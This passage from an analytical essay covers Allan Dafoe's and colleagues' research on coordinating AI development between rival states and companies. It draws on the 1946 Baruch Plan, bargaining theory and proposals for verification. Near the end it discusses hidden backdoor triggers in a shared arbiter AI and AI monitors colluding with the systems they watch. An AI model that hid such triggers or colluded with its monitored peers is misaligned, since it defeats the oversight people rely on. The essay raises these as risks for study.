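Many American officials also saw no hurry. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it needed four. His estimate relied partly on a secret American effort to buy up the world's best uranium ore, so people who doubted him could not examine his reasons. Secrecy misled the armed forces as well. In January 1946 military planners designed an attack on 17 Soviet cities that required 196 bombs, counting reserves, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

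Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. In 2018 Dafoe largely blamed him for the failure, but three years later Dafoe and Zaidi called it "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. The change matters for AI because, if Stalin ruined a workable plan, a similar one might succeed with a more reasonable counterpart. If the real obstacles were staging and inspection, any negotiators would face them.

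Zaidi and Dafoe think that better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. Success might have required Stalin's early death, equal military strength on the two sides, or leaders who were far more afraid of an arms race. Their argument about the obstacles is convincing, but we can't tell from a single failed negotiation which obstacle mattered most. They also had much less historical research to draw on for the Soviet side.

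While only the United States had the bomb, several generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting it. One listener recalled that even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with pacifist sympathies, had argued for attacking first. Americans were tired of war, and their government also lacked the means to attack, with only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and little knowledge of where to aim them. Zaidi and Dafoe think an attack could have become a realistic option if officials had known more about Soviet plants and been more alarmed by Soviet progress. The race model that Dafoe helped to build omits the danger of such an attack, because its leader can deploy early but can't attack the laggard.

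### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe are amazed that the debate over international control of nuclear weapons got as far as it did. Ideas that would normally have sounded naive became official policy because the bomb was so spectacular and the war had discredited ordinary politics. Supporters of international control of AI may get a similar opportunity, but Zaidi and Dafoe warn that AI may not cause such visible harm before governments have to act.

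Much of Zaidi and Dafoe's advice is about politics. Officials who care mainly about national power can be essential allies, but their support is often weak. Baruch quickly lost interest when negotiations stalled. Zaidi and Dafoe also advise technical experts to learn how governments work. The atomic scientists spent much of 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy at home, and had no effective response when Truman appointed Baruch. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest looking for officials close to retirement, who can back an idealistic policy at little risk to themselves.

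Oppenheimer's group also made a technical mistake that is relevant to AI. They hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding material that would make it very hard to use in a bomb, so that countries could have nuclear power without nuclear weapons. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that this was impractical. Separating safe uses from dangerous ones is even harder with AI. As Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris, some steps in processing nuclear material make sense only for a country considering a bomb, whereas people can often use a powerful AI agent built for one task to do something more dangerous.

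Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences, most of which make AI harder to control. Private companies do most AI development. AI already has great economic value, while the value of nuclear energy was still unclear in the 1940s. Governments can detect nuclear tests from outside a country and control nuclear supplies without disrupting much industry. Once a country is sure it can retaliate, more bombs add little to its power, but nobody has identified a similar point for AI.

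The comparison is more encouraging in a few respects. Today's great powers know more about one another than Washington and Moscow did in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the powers' interests were also less opposed than in 1946, but that looks optimistic given the limits the United States began placing on chip exports in 2022. They also described AI as much more public than nuclear technology had been. This has become less true. OpenAI, for example, did not explain how it had built its first reasoning model.

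### When powerful AI becomes cheap

The nuclear comparison is weakest on cost. The American bomb project cost almost $1.9 billion at the time and required enormous factories. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe used estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, to argue that the cost of training an AI model of a given quality falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years.

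A developer pays once to train a model, then pays far less for each task the model performs. In 2018 Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that the computers used to train the first AGI might then be able to run 10 million copies of it.

Cheaper training lets more groups build a powerful model of their own and ignore other people's rules, while cheaper use lets each group do more with the model it has, including attempting many more attacks for the same money. A company that sells access to its model can cut off customers it catches attempting attacks. It loses that power if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone can then copy and run the model. Dafoe considers publishing weights probably the most significant way advanced capabilities spread. That view suits the business of his employer, which sells access to models and keeps their weights private, but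 he is right that nobody can take published weights back.

Dafoe responded to falling costs by arguing that two years is a long time in AI. By the time many groups can afford a given model, the best models will be much better. If responsible developers control those, they can use them to defend against people who misuse older models. He called this "the win condition". Wiblin said this made him nervous because somebody would always have to stay ahead and watch the rest, though he couldn't think of an alternative.

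This hope depends on the offence-defence balance, the cost of doing damage compared with the cost of preventing or repairing it. Dafoe discussed Mark Zuckerberg's argument that publishing weights is safe because well-meaning people have far more money than criminals. If they have 100 dollars for every dollar an attacker has, they can protect themselves when it takes ten dollars to stop a one-dollar attack, but not when it takes a thousand. Dafoe thinks people in AI rely too much on the example of computer security, where a company that learns of a flaw can usually fix it quickly. A biological weapon is much harder to stop, since many people would fall ill before a vaccine reached them. Social habits also change slowly. People can learn that a video call no longer proves who is asking them to transfer money, but teaching everyone a safer procedure is expensive.

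The balance between attack and defence can also shift as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. In each case, extra investment by both sides favoured the attacker when spending was low and the defender when it was high.

A calculation much cruder than their models shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side has the same chance of finding any one of them, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If the chance is 10%, the attacker finds about ten flaws and the defender has already fixed one of them, leaving nine to exploit. At 50% the attacker has 25 left, at 90% nine, and at 99% about one. Cheap AI that searches for flaws could therefore make software less safe for some years before making it safer. Even one remaining flaw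 may be enough for a serious attack, and the calculation doesn't apply to a disease that has no remedy.

A shift towards defence does not always help states either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a later paper by Dafoe and two co-authors, models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage, because they can keep the peace with little spending on arms. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter attacks and any war is large. When offence has a very strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less damaging. If AI reduced a very strong offensive advantage to a moderate one, it could therefore leave both states worse off.

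Dafoe's hope therefore seems reasonable for software, weak for biological weapons, and weaker still between great powers. A government might have two years' warning before a criminal group could afford its best model, but DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in four months. A rival government would also have to believe that the leader was keeping its best models for defence. The United States asked for similar trust in 1946, when it proposed to keep its bombs until the last stage of its plan, but Stalin refused.

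## What would let rival states and companies cooperate?

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that global coordination is "almost a necessary and sufficient condition" for AI to turn out well. He was comparing it with alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their owners intend. He wants more alignment research, but argued that alignment is not sufficient on its own and may not be strictly necessary.

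Dafoe asked listeners to imagine that researchers solve only 90% of the problem, so that AI systems behave well up to some level of capability and become untrustworthy beyond it. If humanity knew this and could act together, everyone could stay below that level and still benefit from the safe systems. If instead every AI obeyed its owner perfectly, but the owners were hostile great powers, they would have the same quarrels and more powerful means of pursuing them.

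AI systems can also do harm that no owner wanted. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs whose rules made sense in normal conditions set off a wave of selling that briefly cut the value of shares by more than a trillion dollars. Stock exchanges can halt trading when this happens, but there is no similar way to stop a war. Wiblin pointed out that if AI ran both sides' forces, an escalation that once took weeks could take minutes.

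Dafoe argues convincingly that obedient AI is not enough. His claim that coordination would be sufficient is weaker, partly because he assumes that a coordinated humanity would also be wise. He describes it as acting "with wisdom and prudence" and able to appoint a reasonable decision maker to judge the risks. But people can agree and still be wrong. In the 90% example, agreement helps only if somebody knows the safe limit, and finding it takes alignment research. Dafoe also warned in his handbook chapter that any political solution to great-power rivalry risks too much centralisation, and at worst global totalitarianism.

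Global coordination may not be necessary either. The online essay *America First* asks whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, since the case for a deal with China assumes that China would overtake it without one. The US government could impose coordination on American companies by making them slow down together. But leads in AI have been short, so a slowdown by one country might not gain much time.

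### Why rivals miss deals that would help both

Dafoe draws on a branch of international-relations theory about why rational opponents fail to reach bargains. Its main explanation is the commitment problem. Suppose two AI companies, A and B, must each decide whether to pause for six months of safety testing. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
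| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and both companies can understand it and still be stuck. Each needs a way to make a binding promise to pause if the other does.

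Rivals can find it easier to cooperate when they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each company pauses until it catches the other racing, and then races for good. A company that cheats gains one point now but loses two in every later round. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. If cheating stays hidden for one extra round, that chance must be at least 58%. Restraint is therefore harder when rivals can hide their progress, or when they think somebody is about to win for good.

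Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion with a much richer model. They thank Dafoe for conversations, but he is not an author. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady speed. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of the safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. The companies race if this risk is low, but if it is high they hold back to the speed of safety research without any law or treaty, a pattern Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can sustain itself. Pacing becomes harder when companies can hide what they have built.

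Rivals can therefore restrain themselves without an agreement, but they may do so later than the public would like, because the companies in the model care only about their own profits. In a simple case, profits would grow by 10% a year if both companies raced, safety research moves at half their top speed, and getting ahead of it carries a fixed yearly risk of disaster. Slowing to the pace of safety research would halve their profit growth to 5%, so both gain from it only if the risk is above about 5% a year. At 4% they would rather race, even though a disaster would then be more likely than not within 18 years.

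Private information is another obstacle. A side that reveals its strengths, or how badly it wants a deal, may give the other an advantage, so both sides bluff and bargain slowly. In his handbook chapter, Dafoe calls the arms control version of this problem the transparency-security tradeoff. Inspectors must see enough to reassure one side without exposing the other, which was one of the difficulties with the Baruch Plan.

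Bargains can also fail because the prize is hard to divide, even though both sides might happily split it in half. Being first to build AGI could be such a prize. The two sides could toss a coin for it, or the winner could compensate the loser, but only if each trusted the other to honour the result. The game theorist Robert Powell argued that basically every failure to cooperate is a commitment problem, because two sides that could bind themselves to obey a fair judge would have no reason to fight.

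Being strong can make this problem worse. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) point out that a threat works only if the target also believes it will be left alone if it complies. Power makes the threat more believable but the assurance less so, because a state that can punish refusal can also come back with new demands. The paper is about coercion in general, but the argument applies to a United States that is far ahead in AI. China might refuse limits that seemed reasonable in themselves because accepting them would leave it more dependent on American goodwill.

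### Promises that others can check

In the handbook chapter, Dafoe says a government might drop out of the race on its own if its leaders understood the dangers better. Its rival might then become more ambitious, but he expects the overall risk to fall in most cases. Mutual restraint is more demanding because both sides must agree on what is too dangerous, find ways to observe each other, and usually punish violations.

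Dafoe thinks outside organisations could take over some of this work from diplomats. Safety groups could propose standards, and an impartial body could check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. If governments are racing partly for prestige, as they probably did in space, outsiders might also steer them towards more useful ways of earning it. He admits that an international body with the power to impose sanctions or control materials is far from politically realistic today.

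Dafoe was also one of 59 co-authors on a more detailed set of proposals, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues, 2020). The paper examines how developers could make claims about their systems that outsiders can verify. It recommends independent audits, rewards for people who find flaws, shared records of accidents, and better ways to measure how much computing power a project uses.

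*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023), which Dafoe co-wrote with ten others, discusses four possible bodies. A commission would build scientific agreement about the risks, another organisation would set standards and might monitor compliance, a partnership would spread access to the technology, and a joint project would do safety research. The commission would be the easiest to create, because no government would have to give up anything to join it. A body that monitored compliance would face the same difficulty with inspection as in 1946.

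NIPP (2026), an American defence policy think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control. It argues that officials can count and cap weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over its industrial inputs. It adds that China is behind in important areas and would gain from slowing everyone else down. NIPP's argument is a good reason not to copy a missile treaty, but the inputs it lists include computing power and chip factories, which are physical and easier to count than software. Dafoe also considers hardware one of the most tangible things to monitor, though he warns that the same chips serve harmless and dangerous purposes.

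Companies could begin with shared standards. Speaking for Google in the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe said neither companies nor society would benefit if each company kept its own safety framework. He pointed to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on common standards, and to a safety research fund that his team helped set up. Wiblin objected that almost all AI companies said they wanted binding rules but had yet to lobby for a law that would really constrain them. Dafoe replied that Google had taken its voluntary commitments to the White House very seriously, and that its framework was an early form of regulation.

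Dafoe may well be right about the effort inside Google. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary standard as soon as following it hurts its business, which is when the standard matters most. Shared standards do more to solve the information problem, because companies that run the same tests can compare their results.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (2022), a preliminary draft by Dafoe's former colleagues Stafford and Trager, models a bargain that could hold without an enforcer. A laggard gives up one dangerous line of research, and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

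Paying the laggard to stay out of the race would often fail. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop once it was too far ahead for the laggard to catch up, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, so the leader still has a reason to keep its promise. In the model, such bargains can survive even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

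When the final prize is large and smaller advances along the way are also valuable, the deal requires the laggard to be close enough to worry the leader but not too close. Stafford and Trager compare the deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, though alliances with nuclear-armed states also helped keep that number low.

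This is a clever answer to the commitment problem, but the nuclear treaty relies on separating power stations from bombs, and peaceful and military uses are much harder to separate in AI. The United States has also been restricting China's access to chips, so such a bargain would reverse its policy. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues more modestly that both countries would gain from sharing advances in testing and safety. It notes that China has four years' experience of detailed AI regulation and may produce future safety breakthroughs. This exchange would do less to restrain a competitor that is behind, though it would also involve giving less away.

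### Could AI help rivals to cooperate?

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe and seven co-authors set out the research programme that the Cooperative AI Foundation now promotes. He is a trustee of the foundation, according to the Oxford Martin School, so he has an interest in the programme's success.

The programme is about skill, which Dafoe distinguishes from niceness. Chatbots are already polite and eager to help, but a company that sends an AI to negotiate a contract does not want it to be generous to the other side. Dafoe wants a negotiator that is loyal to its owner and can still find a deal that benefits both sides.

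One of Dafoe's ideas addresses private information. Two rivals could put their AI negotiators in a sealed "box" where they exchange secrets freely, and only a proposed deal or the news that there was none would come out. Another idea is a mediator that both sides trust to weigh their interests. Google DeepMind has built an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, which summarises people's political views and drafts statements they can all accept. Its researchers reported that it did this better than the human mediators they hired. But the participants were discussing policy and had much less to fear from one another than hostile governments do.

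Of the ideas for making commitments, Dafoe finds one from the researcher Carl Shulman the most compelling. Two rivals' AI systems would together build a third, check that it favoured neither side, and give it the power to decide. Wiblin was wary of plans that depend on solving a problem people have failed to solve throughout history, and Dafoe agreed that nobody should count on solving it. Even a perfectly fair third AI would need control over real weapons and factories, and each government would want the other to hand over its own first. American and Soviet negotiators could not solve this timing problem in 1946.

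The two sides might also be unable to check the third AI. People can often understand one another because they share a biology and much of a culture, and democracies can read each other's newspapers. AI systems may have much stranger goals. An AI might, for example, stake everything it has on a coin toss, which few people would do. Its makers could also hide a backdoor in it, a trigger that makes it behave completely differently. Wiblin suggested that people could learn to trust an AI by testing exact copies of it in many situations, but those tests would miss a well-hidden trigger. Inspecting the system's inner workings might not reveal the trigger either, and a negotiator has good reasons to refuse such an inspection.

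Another objection is that AI will learn to cooperate without special effort, since an agent that cannot deal with others is a poor product. Dafoe accepts that this will happen to some extent. He calls the extreme version of this view the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", the idea that AGI will be so good at cooperating that it solves the world's coordination problems as a by-product. He replies that AI needs this skill early, before it creates disruptions that people cannot manage. As with safety research, extra effort is best spent on what customers won't pay for. Companies will build AI that haggles over prices, but they have much less reason to build tools that help the United States and China verify compliance with a treaty.

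Cooperation can also harm people who are left out of it. Companies that fix prices and students who share exam answers are cooperating, and the Mafia cooperates very well. Dafoe compares cooperative skill to trade, which hurts some people but in the end benefits almost everyone. That comparison is reassuring only as long as people have something to offer. Wiblin gave the example of farm animals, which cannot bargain and have suffered greatly as humans have become better at working together. Dafoe agreed that this might be a warning for people, if AI systems come to deal with one another far more easily than with us.

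Dafoe thinks collusion among AI systems is probably one of the programme's biggest dangers. Developers increasingly use some AI systems to monitor others, which works only if the monitors don't collude with the systems they are watching. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have argued instead for AI that might be brilliant at materials science but socially simple, so that people can manage it. Dafoe still favours giving AI cooperative skills because he thinks global coordination matters so much, but he puts investigating the objection at the top of the agenda. The danger is greatest when researchers train AI agents to bargain with one another, and much smaller when a tool helps two human negotiators find a compromise.

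### How far had cooperation come by September 2026?

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 people eventually signed. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Much like Dafoe, they said every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

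The signatories did not agree on what those tools should be. The Decoder reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he did not know what form they should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult.

Dafoe does not appear to have commented publicly on the statement. His name is not among the 867 on a GitHub user's copy of the list from 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026). He may still have signed, since another 267 people had signed anonymously by then and more signed later. Edward Hughes and Tantum Collins, two of his co-authors on Cooperative AI, did sign.

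In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough and that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that protection could keep up. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) urged readers to take the warning seriously, but not to use it as cover for entrenching American companies or escalating rivalry with Beijing. This is the problem of exclusion again, because a pact among today's leaders in AI could make them safer and also protect them from competitors.

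Fudenberg and Koh report that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis was among the industry leaders who then supported pacing. Shane Legg, another co-founder, had signed the July statement. Their support does not make pacing Google's policy. The DeepMind Institute, a platform started by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, hosts an essay by Hassabis on testing advanced models, with a disclaimer that its essays do not represent Google's official view.

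Governments have moved more slowly. The American think tank IFP recommended that Washington use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. If the two governments agreed on limits, each would still need a reason to respect them when breaking them looked advantageous.
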